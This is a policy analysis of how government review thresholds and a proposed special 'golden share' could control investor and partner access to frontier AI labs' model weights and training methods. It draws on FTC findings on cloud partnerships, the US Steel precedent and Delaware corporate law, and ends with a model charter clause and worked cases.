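The FTC staff found that "multiple partnerships" gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technologies, among which they counted models, training methods and source code. The study covered only three partnerships, two of them with Anthropic, so at least one Anthropic partnership must have included such access, although the report does not identify it.

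One company called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology. In at least one partnership, staff could spend most of their time working with the other company. One cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another described its partnership as a bridge until its own model became competitive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, claimed in November 2023 that his company could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

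The cloud companies also saw customer numbers, weekly revenue and forecasts of the lab's need for computing power, which the CFIUS definition of technical information mostly leaves out. One of them called its partnership a multi-year crystal ball for planning its data centers and chips. Amazon and Anthropic have publicly described how they work together on Amazon's chips, and that kind of project requires each company to share information with the other.

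It is harder to tell whether this access came with the shares or with the supply contracts. One cloud company said publicly that different teams had negotiated its investment and its cloud agreement. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. The labs also spent much of the invested money on their investors' cloud services.

### Gulf funds with undisclosed terms

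MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor in OpenAI, has also invested in Anthropic. The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. The size of each fund's stake is undisclosed, as are any rights to vote, receive information, hold board positions or be consulted.

The stakes are almost certainly below 10 percent. The investors in Anthropic's September 2025 round together bought about 7 percent of the company at its announced $183 billion valuation. OpenAI's October 2024 round was worth about 4 percent of its $157 billion valuation. OpenAI's March 2026 round was larger, but its leading strategic partners bought part of it, which left a smaller share for everyone else.

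When a fund such as MGX holds small stakes in two competing labs, the investments can be more sensitive than either percentage suggests. If both labs gave MGX technical briefings, the same analysts could compare the two labs' methods. Without any briefings, MGX would have only a financial interest in the AI industry. A 1 percent stake could come with either arrangement.

### The deals under each test

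The table applies the tests to each investment regardless of the investor's nationality. It treats the lab's models as protected technology, although most of them do not meet the current CFIUS definition. It also counts access under a supply contract that was part of the same partnership as the investment.

| Investment | Stake | Over 10 percent? | Over 25 percent? | Technical information? | Board position? | Involvement in decisions? |
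|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI, 2019 | Undisclosed | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes, the right to appoint a director | Yes |
| Microsoft in OpenAI, from October 2025 | About 27 percent at first | Yes | At first, perhaps not now | Yes | None known | Probably |
| Amazon in Anthropic, 2026 | 14.7 percent, projected | Equity yes, votes no | No | Probably | None known | Yes in 2024, now unclear |
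| Google in Anthropic, 2026 | 13.7 percent, projected | Equity yes, votes no | No | Probably | None known | Yes in 2024, now unclear |
| MGX in OpenAI | Undisclosed | Almost certainly not | No | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority in Anthropic | Undisclosed | Almost certainly not | No | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The entry "probably" for Amazon and Google reflects the FTC's unnamed findings and the fact that both companies host Anthropic's models.

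A 10 percent equity threshold gives the same result as the access test for Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2026. This counts against the premise that technology and influence do not follow equity. The results match because the companies with the most computing power to offer also have the most money to invest, so they buy large stakes and sign large supply contracts at the same time. However, the FTC chose these partnerships because they were the largest. Smaller deals would test the premise better, but their terms are mostly secret.

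The equity threshold does worse on timing. Amazon invested its first $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, entirely through convertible notes. A threshold that counted only issued shares would have treated this investment as a stake of zero, even though Amazon was already Anthropic's main cloud provider and had the right to advise its management. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI raises a similar problem. The money went into a limited partnership that capped investors' profits, so it is unclear what a percentage would have measured, but the contract included the right to appoint a director from the beginning.

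A voting threshold at any level would miss both Amazon and Google. Companies that want to avoid merger review often choose non-voting shares, so the threshold would be most likely to miss the investors with the most reason to avoid attention.

Only Microsoft meets the 25 percent threshold, and it may no longer do so. If Microsoft bought no shares in OpenAI's March 2026 round, and the reported $852 billion valuation included the new money, that round alone reduced its stake from 27 to about 23 percent. The dilution would not have reduced Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models. Amazon would stay just below 25 percent even if all its notes converted.

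The involvement trigger produces the most false alarms. The wording of Amazon's and Google's consultation rights closely resembles that of a standard letter that American venture funds request from the companies they back. Many funds ask for it because American pension law treats them more favorably if they have a contractual right to take part in management. A fund may sign twenty such letters and never advise any of the companies. If Anthropic had needed the government's consent for each letter, officials would have spent much of their time reviewing financial investors. They could instead approve the standard letter in advance and examine only those investors that also supply or compete with the lab.

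The letter is not always harmless, though. The same sentence that gives a pension fund's adviser an occasional meeting also gives Google a chance to discuss strategy with a competitor that relies on Google for chips. The CMA could tell the difference only by reading internal documents after the companies had signed.

The percentage tests give a clear answer for the Gulf funds, but outsiders such as journalists and foreign regulators can't apply the access test because they don't know the terms of the deals. A government with a special share could require the lab to disclose those terms.

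### Whether written rights predict access

Written rights predicted technical access fairly well in these deals. A license gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's models, a disclosure duty gave it further information, and agreements between the companies provided for embedded engineers. An official who had read every contract would have had a good idea of what each cloud company could learn, but not of how much its engineers actually learned.

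Influence was less predictable. The CMA noted that Microsoft had few formal governance rights but had regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and considerable influence over its commercial policy. In November 2023 Microsoft pressured OpenAI's board by offering jobs to its staff, which required no contractual right. Microsoft's license made the offer more credible, because staff who moved could have continued much of the same work.

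Some contract terms also influence a lab without giving anyone a part in its decisions. The FTC staff found that in at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud service. If the cloud company was not ready, the lab presumably had to wait. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. A lab that postpones a release to finish its safety tests may miss such a target. Google would not have to attend a meeting or give advice, so the consultation wording in FIRRMA would not clearly cover the arrangement, and no share-based threshold would cover it.

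Regulators can use the written contracts only if they can see them. Google signed its first side letter in October 2022, but the CMA didn't learn of the rights in it until April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon. The companies had announced the investments and the cloud agreements, but not the right to advise. An access-based trigger with no duty to disclose side letters would have failed for a year and a half on one of the most closely watched investments in the industry.

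### What a stock market listing would change

A listing makes some of these terms public. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its prospectus, and reporters found in them the cap on Amazon's stake and Google's revenue condition. Companies can ask to withhold sensitive passages, so the public may still not see the technical details that would matter most to a special shareholder.

Listed companies also have to be more careful about what they tell shareholders. American securities rules generally forbid them to give important nonpublic information to selected investors unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. This would discourage a lab from casually briefing a fund manager who trades its shares, but would do little to limit what it tells a cloud company whose engineers already work under a confidentiality agreement.

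Ownership would become harder to control in advance. A buyer on the stock market receives no special rights, so the access test would rightly ignore almost all such purchases, but a 10 percent equity threshold would eventually require the government to examine a large manager of index funds. Anthropic's share structure would make this less likely if the threshold counted votes, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9 percent of them. An investor would need about a fifth of the Class A shares to reach 10 percent of the votes and slightly more than half to reach 25 percent.

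Investors with more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares must report their holdings publicly. The rule doesn't apply to non-voting stock, so a special shareholder could not rely on it to track the kind of shares Amazon and Google own. The lab would have to report those holdings itself.

### Passive holders and partners without shares

Critics of the argument can point out that it works poorly for a large shareholder that asks for nothing today but acquires influence later, and for a partner that owns no shares but has the deepest access.

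If a passive shareholder later asks for a board seat or technical briefings, a trigger that also covers new rights in existing investments would apply at that point. Influence that never appears in a contract is harder to address. A holder of 15 percent can push down the share price by selling, and a lab that pays its researchers partly in shares has a reason to prevent that. The hope of further investment can also give a shareholder influence. In a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the prospect of investment in later rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power even if they received only shares. He proposed taking the money without other commitments and refusing if the investors asked for more.

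An equity threshold does bring such a holder to the government's attention, but the government cannot tell from the threshold whether the holder has any influence. A fund with 2 percent of a lab and plenty of cash for the next round might have more influence than an index fund with 12 percent. The objection still holds against a veto that depends only on written rights. Few investors will ever own a fifth or a quarter of a frontier developer, so reviewing them all would take little work, and the review would also cover a buyer who was quietly working toward a majority.

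Partners without shares are becoming more important as labs buy more computing power. Mowshowitz counts about $800 billion in Anthropic's computing commitments, compared with $141 billion raised from investors. According to Rijo, $42 billion of notes from Broadcom, a chip designer, cover Anthropic's chip rent at 9 percent compound interest. Broadcom has no stake in Anthropic unless it also owns shares or its notes can convert into them. Yet a creditor and supplier of that size can expect detailed answers about the lab's plans, and may need to know how the lab's models use the chips.

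The CMA accepts that a supply contract alone can create material influence if a lab becomes dependent on the supplier. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA did not find such influence in Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral, so not every cloud contract has this effect.

Neither kind of trigger, as written, covers a partner with no shares. The access test is easier to fix because drafters can extend it to contracts, whereas no ownership threshold would cover such a partner.

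## Turning a trigger for review into a trigger for a veto

A special share can cover a partner that owns no shares, because its drafters are not bound by the CFIUS statute's limits. But its holder also lacks the powers that the statute gives CFIUS. The committee has authority over foreign investors whether or not the American company agrees. It can demand documents, penalize false answers and impose conditions on a deal, and it has to decide within fixed periods. A special share binds one company through its charter, so any deadlines, information rights and grounds for refusal have to be written into that charter.

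The statute puts the president's finding of a security threat beyond judicial review, according to *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review. When the government acts as a shareholder, however, a state court can interpret the charter much as it would a contract. The president can also order a foreign investor to sell, while a charter binds only the company and its shareholders. A charter that forbids Tarn Labs to hand over model weights cannot make a cloud company that owns no shares give them back.

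### The share in US Steel

The nearest American example is the special share in US Steel. Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy the company in December 2023. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, and President Trump ordered a new review in April. In June he agreed to lift the prohibition if the companies signed a national security agreement with CFIUS (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion in US Steel. The government received a share with no economic value, the right to appoint one director, and a veto over certain decisions. The agreement is confidential (Weil, *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*), but US Steel filed its new charter with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

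The government could demand the share because a foreign buyer needed its clearance. CFIUS has nothing to clear when a lab raises money only from Americans, so the government would need the lab's agreement or a new law to get a special share. CFIUS could ask for a special share the next time a foreign fund invests in a lab. However, the statute requires any agreement it makes in return for clearance to resolve the security concern that the foreign deal poses, and a veto over Amazon's access would be hard to justify as a way to resolve a concern about an Emirati fund.

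The charter of June 2025, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes, requires the government's consent before US Steel does any of the following:

- amends its charter
- changes its name, moves its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moves its legal home outside the United States
- reduces or delays the promised investment
- closes, idles or sells its Granite City works before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, with exceptions for temporary idling and events beyond its control
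- departs from the government's recommendations on trade cases
- makes a material acquisition of an American competitor of the company or its suppliers
- sells steel for six months at an average price below 85 percent of a published index
- accepts direct financial help from the Japanese government, with some exceptions
- cuts employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030
- makes material changes to where it buys raw materials and steel

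None of these acts concerns access to information. The charter mentions technology only in an exception to the last item, which allows some imports that would speed up technology transfer to US Steel. The omission makes sense because Nippon bought the whole company and was entitled to its secrets, and American politicians worried about plant closures. The confidential agreement may contain rules on information. It may also contain further vetoes, since the companies' summary mentions moving jobs abroad, which is not on the charter's list.

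Most of the listed acts are easy to notice. When US Steel plans to close a plant, its workers find out, and anyone with the company's sales figures can check its prices against the index. But if Tarn gave a supplier its training methods, people outside the two companies might never know. A special share over a lab would therefore need reporting duties that are less important in steel.

### Who consents, and what has happened since

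While Donald Trump is president, consent has to come from him or a person he designates. At any other time, it has to come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The charter gives Trump's full name. The White House told reporters that the share belongs to "whoever the president is," but the wording is specific to Trump, according to Spotlight PA (2025).

In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump delegated the consent rights to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, to the board. The letter cites a later version of the charter, so the list of acts may have changed. Appointing a director is a practical way for the government to learn what a company is planning. But directors owe duties to the company, usually including confidentiality, so a lab's charter should specify what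 the director may tell the government.

The June 2025 clause sets no deadline for the president to decide and does not specify grounds for refusal. Because it requires written consent, silence has the effect of a refusal.

Accounts of the veto's use conflict. In September 2025, US Steel announced it would close its Granite City works in Illinois, which employed 800 people. *Tools of Statecraft* reports that the administration vetoed the closure and the company complied. In a January 2026 interview, US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, denied that there had been a veto and said the company had restarted a furnace there because of higher demand (CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). In June 2026, a reporter asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the government had exercised its share. He answered "a little bit," but indicated that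 it had not been necessary because the two sides generally agreed (CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*).

These accounts may both be true if a conversation changed the company's mind before it made a formal request. Lutnick said Burritt could call him or the president when something came up. But a veto exercised over the phone leaves no record of what the company asked for or why the government objected.

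The share gave the steelworkers' union some job protections before its 2026 contract talks began, but it did not stop the company from moving work to non-union plants, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026). The union later reached a tentative agreement that included $4.5 billion of investment at its members' plants. It considered this better security than the national security agreement alone, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). The union had good reason to want a promise in its own contract, because it can enforce a labor contract but cannot make the president use his veto.

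### Whose access counts

A clause limited to foreign persons would follow existing law and be easy to defend, but it would let Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia receive anything. A clause limited to competitors would require Tarn to decide whether a chip maker with a small research model is a competitor. The chip maker could also start work on a larger model a month after receiving Tarn's files.

Covering everyone is simpler. A stolen copy of the weights does the same damage whoever lost it, and an American start-up may guard its copy less carefully than a Japanese bank would. The drafters can keep the work manageable by limiting the clause to weights, unpublished training methods and details of the security around them, which most of Tarn's customers and shareholders never need.

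The access trigger should also apply without an investment, so that nobody has to work out whether a supplier's access came from its shares or its contract.

### Recipients who need no consent

Tarn cannot ask the government before every new researcher starts work, so the charter has to exempt staff. The exemption should cover contractors who work under Tarn's direction, but not engineers on loan from a cloud company, because they take what they learn back to their employer.

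Auditors, insurers and lawyers also need some protected information, mostly about security. They are professionally bound to keep it confidential, and they have little use for a training method. Courts and regulators can demand information by law, and a charter could not stop them.

Safety evaluators are outside groups that test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Some of their tests require access to the weights, such as checking whether a little extra training would remove a model's safeguards. If evaluators needed government consent for that access, a government eager to see a model released could refuse the group most likely to find a problem. A lab that disliked outside testing could also blame the government for delays. It is safer to exempt evaluators as a class and regulate how they store what they receive.

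Cloud hosts are harder to exempt because they are also the labs' largest suppliers. The exemption should cover only hosts whose staff cannot read the model weights. Any other host would need consent once for the whole contract, not for each new data center.

Under all of these exemptions, recipients should get only what their task requires and should not be allowed to use it for anything else. A host that wanted to train its own models on Tarn's methods would then need consent like anyone else.

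### Grounds for refusal

If the charter lets the government refuse for any reason, officials can act quickly and never have to reveal secret intelligence, but they can also refuse because the lab's chief executive criticized the president. Allowing refusal only for "national security" does little to prevent such abuse, since almost anything important can be described that way.

A more useful standard would allow a refusal only if the access would create a serious security risk that conditions could not adequately reduce. The government would then have to consider whether Tarn could give the partner less information or keep the work on its own premises. The company could argue for a particular plan, and the government could decide not to use its veto. *Tools of Statecraft* argues that this flexibility is an advantage of special shares over ordinary CFIUS agreements, which usually set fixed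 rules.

The charter also needs a procedure for vetoes. When the Chinese-owned company Ralls sued over the order to sell its wind farms, a federal appeals court held in 2014 that the Constitution required the government to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply. That ruling covered orders under the CFIUS statute, but the drafters of a special share could promise the same treatment by contract. They should also let the lab challenge a veto in court, although a judge may be reluctant to second-guess officials about a foreign intelligence service.

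### Deadlines and silence

A lab's suppliers and investors will not wait months for a decision. Ten working days should be enough for a request about access if the lab submits the contract with it. A large share purchase takes longer to review because officials have to find out who is behind the buyer. The charter should let the government extend each period once. It should also make the period begin even if officials want more documents, because otherwise they could delay it by repeatedly asking for more.

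Many consent clauses treat silence as consent, which encourages the government to answer. This is dangerous for an AI lab because a partner could obtain the weights during a government shutdown just because no official was at work. If silence counted as refusal instead, a shutdown could delay the lab's next supply of chips.

Whether the government's silence counts as consent or refusal should depend on whether officials can reverse the decision later. Officials who overlook the purchase of a 22 percent stake can still object when the buyer asks for technical briefings, but they cannot undo a transfer of weights. Silence could therefore count as consent for a large minority stake and as refusal for access or a majority stake. When silence blocks a deal, Tarn should be able to ask a court to order a prompt answer.

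### What a lab can recover

A company can largely reverse an unauthorized share purchase by refusing to register the shares, suspending their votes and arranging a sale, as BAE Systems may do with excess foreign holdings. It can also remove an observer the same day.

Some disclosed secrets are easier to replace than others. If an outsider learns how Tarn protects its weights, Tarn can soon make that information out of date by changing its keys and moving its servers. If the outsider learns how to bypass a model's safeguards, Tarn may be able to fix the weakness. But a copied model remains useful until much better ones are available, and a training method may be useful for longer. Officials with limited time should therefore spend most of it on requests for weights and training methods.

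The best protection is to prevent the disclosure. Each contract should give the partner no right to protected information until the government consents. Tarn can also let the partner's engineers use the weights on a machine that prevents copying. A contract could set a fixed payment for every unauthorized copy, although a wealthy state fund might regard that as the price of the model.

### What Delaware law can make void

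US Steel, Anthropic and OpenAI's business are all Delaware corporations. Delaware law gives companies broad freedom to use their charters to create a class of stock with special consent rights.

A separate contract with the company would be riskier. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed a stockholder agreement that gave its founder extensive rights over its decisions. A shareholder later sued, and Delaware's Court of Chancery held that the agreement unlawfully restricted the board. The court recognized that the same rights would have been valid in the charter, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026). The Delaware Supreme Court reversed because the shareholder had sued too late, without deciding whether the agreement was valid.

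The delay mattered because the court considered the agreement voidable. A void act never has legal effect, but a voidable one stands until a court sets it aside, and the court may refuse to do so if the challenger waited too long. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* explains that the agreement was voidable rather than void because the plaintiff had found no mandatory rule that would have prevented the company from adopting the same terms in its charter.

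Delaware allows a charter to require consent to a share transfer and to force a holder to sell. But a new restriction binds shares already issued only if their holders agree to it or vote for it, and it may not bind a buyer who had no notice of it. The government should therefore get the lab's large shareholders to vote for the special share when the lab creates it.

The law is less certain about contracts with outsiders. Under the US Steel charter, any listed act taken without consent is "null and void ab initio, ultra vires," meaning void from the beginning and beyond the company's powers. The words "ultra vires" may weaken the clause, because under Section 124 of Delaware's corporation law an act is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it (Counsel Stack's *Delaware § 124*, 2026). A shareholder can ask a court to stop the act, but the act stands until the court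 does so. If the court stops a contract, the other party may receive compensation, but not for expected profits (FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 124*).

In the Delaware Court of Chancery case *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau* (2012), a shareholder claimed that a merger had violated the company's charter, and the defendants relied on section 124. The court held that the shareholder could not undo the merger because it had not sued to stop it. The ruling surprised a commentator at Widener Law, who had understood section 124 to be narrower. It is unclear whether a court would apply the section the same way to a missing government consent. Drafters could reduce the risk by leaving out "ultra vires" and describing the consent as an approval the contract needs before it takes effect.

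As a shareholder, the government could ask a court to stop a transfer of weights if it found out in time. After a transfer, section 124 lets the company sue its officers for losses caused by an unauthorized act. That may not help much if the partner paid Tarn $2 billion for the weights, because Tarn would have made money. The harm would fall on the public, so the agreement with the government would need a separate penalty for that harm.

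### A model clause

The following clause combines a percentage limb with an access limb. "The Holder" is the government department that owns the special share.

> 1. Unless the Holder consents, Tarn may not register an acquisition of shares that takes any person, together with others acting in concert, to 20 percent or more of Tarn's votes or equity. A person's own rights to obtain shares count as shares.
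>
> 2. Unless the Holder consents, neither Tarn nor any subsidiary may grant any person, whether or not they invest, any of the following:
> (a) access to model weights, unpublished training methods or the security arrangements that protect them;
> (b) a right to sit on, observe or nominate a member of a governing body;
> (c) a right to approve or veto a model release, a security rule or another person's access under (a).
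> A right counts from the day it is granted, even if nobody uses it. Votes that all ordinary shareholders cast on the same terms do not count.
>
> 3. Clause 2(a) does not apply to people who work under Tarn's direction and for no other company; auditors, insurers and lawyers; authorities with a legal right to the information; outside safety evaluators; or hosts whose staff cannot read the weights in storage or in use. These recipients may receive only what their task requires and must agree to use it for nothing else.
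>
> 4. The Holder may refuse only if the acquisition or grant would create a serious national security risk that conditions cannot adequately reduce. It must give unclassified reasons, and Tarn may challenge them in court. The Holder has 30 days to decide under clause 1 and ten working days under clause 2, and may extend each period once by the same length. If it does not decide in time, it is treated as having consented to a holding below 50 percent and refused anything else.
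>
> 5. Shares acquired in breach carry no votes, and Tarn must have them sold. Tarn must end any access granted in breach and notify the Holder within 24 hours. Every contract that grants a right under clause 2 must make that right conditional on the Holder's consent.

The percentages in clause 1 cover both votes and equity because large investors in labs often hold non-voting shares. The word "acquisition" protects a shareholder whose percentage rises only because Tarn bought back other people's shares.

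### Four cases

**A passive pension fund buys 12 percent.** The fund is below the 20 percent limit and receives no information or board rights, so Tarn does not need consent. A 10 percent limit would have required a review of an investor that wants only dividends and a higher share price. If the fund asks for a board observer two years later, clause 2(b) applies to the new right, and officials can examine the fund. Until then, the clause does not cover the fund's informal influence. The fund could threaten to sell its shares if Tarn delays a model, and the threat might affect Tarn's decision.

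Suppose a foreign state fund wants to buy 3 percent of Tarn and receive quarterly technical briefings. If the briefings can include training methods, Tarn needs the government's consent before it grants the right to them, however small the stake. The government might approve briefings that report only milestones, or require the fund to keep its analysts away from any competing lab in which it invests. If the government refuses, the fund can still buy its 3 percent, because the veto covers only the briefings. If the fund won't invest without them, Tarn can infer that access was part of what the fund wanted.

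A cloud host will run Tarn's newest model in six data centers. Because the host owns no shares in Tarn, the contract would fall outside the covered investment rule even if the host were foreign. Under the model clause, the contract is exempt if the host's machines prevent its administrators from reading the weights. Otherwise, Tarn needs one consent for all six sites. The government will rarely refuse outright, because Tarn cannot serve its customers without computing power. However, the government could require better hardware or limit the number of administrators.

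Finally, an outside safety evaluator receives the weights for three weeks to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Clause 3 exempts it, so Tarn needs no consent. But the evaluator has agreed to use the information only for its task, and Tarn's lawyers could argue that publishing a bad result is a different use. Clause 3 should therefore expressly allow evaluators to report their findings, as long as they leave out the weights, Tarn's secret methods and instructions for misuse. The drafters would also have to define "evaluator", because otherwise a competitor could set up a small testing company and ask for the weights.

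### How many requests to expect

The number of requests depends on how many investors, suppliers and customers the lab has. The figures below are invented assumptions for a large lab, and drafters should replace them with counts from the lab's own contracts.

| Event | Assumption for one year | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| An investor reaches 20 percent | Once every five years | 0.2 |
| Investors negotiate technical briefings | One in ten of 60 new investors | 6 |
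| Investors receive board, observer or nomination rights | Two funding rounds, two rights in each | 4 |
| Partners receive approval or veto rights | Three contracts | 3 |
| A host's staff can read the weights | Half of four new hosting contracts | 2 |
| Chip makers adapt hardware to a new model | Six projects | 6 |
| Customers run the weights on their own machines | Ten customers | 10 |
| Possible merger partners inspect technical files | Three companies | 3 |
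| **Total** | | **About 34** |

Five such labs would make 171 requests a year, about half as many as the 347 filings CFIUS handled in 2025. If each request took ten days of an official's time, the five labs would keep about eight officials busy.

The exemptions matter more than any single trigger. Suppose Tarn also hires 1,500 technical employees and 400 contractors in the year, and shares protected information with 60 outside advisers, 20 evaluators and two exempt hosts. Without clause 3, it would need 1,982 further consents, bringing the total to roughly 2,000.

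The estimate also depends on Tarn's business. If Tarn let 200 customers instead of ten run its weights on their own machines, the total would rise to about 224. The government would then need to approve a standard contract in advance. It should also let one consent cover updated versions of the same model, because six chip makers receiving a new version every month would otherwise generate 72 requests a year.

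### Overload, politics and lost investment

Thirty-four requests a year is a small number, but they will arrive in clusters. On these assumptions, each funding round produces about five at once, and a launch may bring several more from chip makers and hosts. Even a short delay can be expensive when a lab has rented thousands of chips. A small permanent staff who know the lab would help, as would standard contracts that the government has already approved. Critics would still be right to worry that officials who are blamed for a first leak may treat every later request as a potential leak and refuse more often, which a deadline cannot prevent.

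A president's political use of the veto is a more serious danger. Bauerle Danzman, a fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, noted Trump's claim that the US Steel share gave him "total control" over the business decisions it covers. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, told Bloomberg Law that the share was "a wild card" for workers under a president who was not consistently pro-union. A president could hold up a lab's hosting contract until the lab hired a political ally or changed how its chatbot answered questions about him.

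*Tools of Statecraft* defends the US Steel share partly by arguing that a company has to consent to such an agreement and can abandon its deal instead. That defense is weak once the share exists, because the company can no longer walk away. A narrow list of triggers protects the company better. The US Steel charter covers prices, salaries and suppliers, and each gives the president something to bargain with. The model clause gives the government no say over prices, wages or an AI model's answers to users.

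Several details would also make abuse harder. The charter should give the share to a department, not a named person. When the government publishes its yearly figures on requests and refusals, it should add its reasons after a suitable delay. Tarn should have to record any conversation with an official about a possible request, so that the government cannot exercise the veto entirely by phone. None of this would stop a determined president, who could also use export controls or government contracts against a lab. But the rule that silence means refusal makes it especially easy for officials to pressure a lab, and only quick access to a court would limit that pressure.

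The effect on investment depends on who is investing. Reuben Miller, an analyst at Mergermarket, which reports on company takeovers, warned that the US Steel share might discourage foreign investors who feared having the US government as a partner (Herald-Star's *Nippon Steel finalizes $15B takeover of U.S. Steel* (2025)). Burritt, however, called the share "fantastic" in Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026) and said that the company's investment commitments gave it more certainty than before. But he has an obvious reason to praise the share, since the government can use it to veto his decisions, and Nippon had already promised the money to get its deal approved.

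The better reply to Miller is that most investors, such as a fund that buys 5 percent for the return, need no consent under the model clause. Such a fund may even prefer a lab that cannot give its secrets away without permission. The clause burdens investors who want technical information or a board position, and anyone who wants to buy the whole company. Shareholders may receive a lower price if the need for government consent discourages some bidders. *Tools of Statecraft* accepts that continuing government involvement could deter an acquisition altogether when the risk is low.

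A special share in only one lab would also put that lab at a disadvantage. If Tarn needed ten working days to send a model to a chip maker and its closest competitor needed none, the chip maker might adapt its hardware to the competitor's model first. The government could avoid this by negotiating the same clause with every frontier developer, but any company that refused would gain an advantage unless Congress required them all to accept it.
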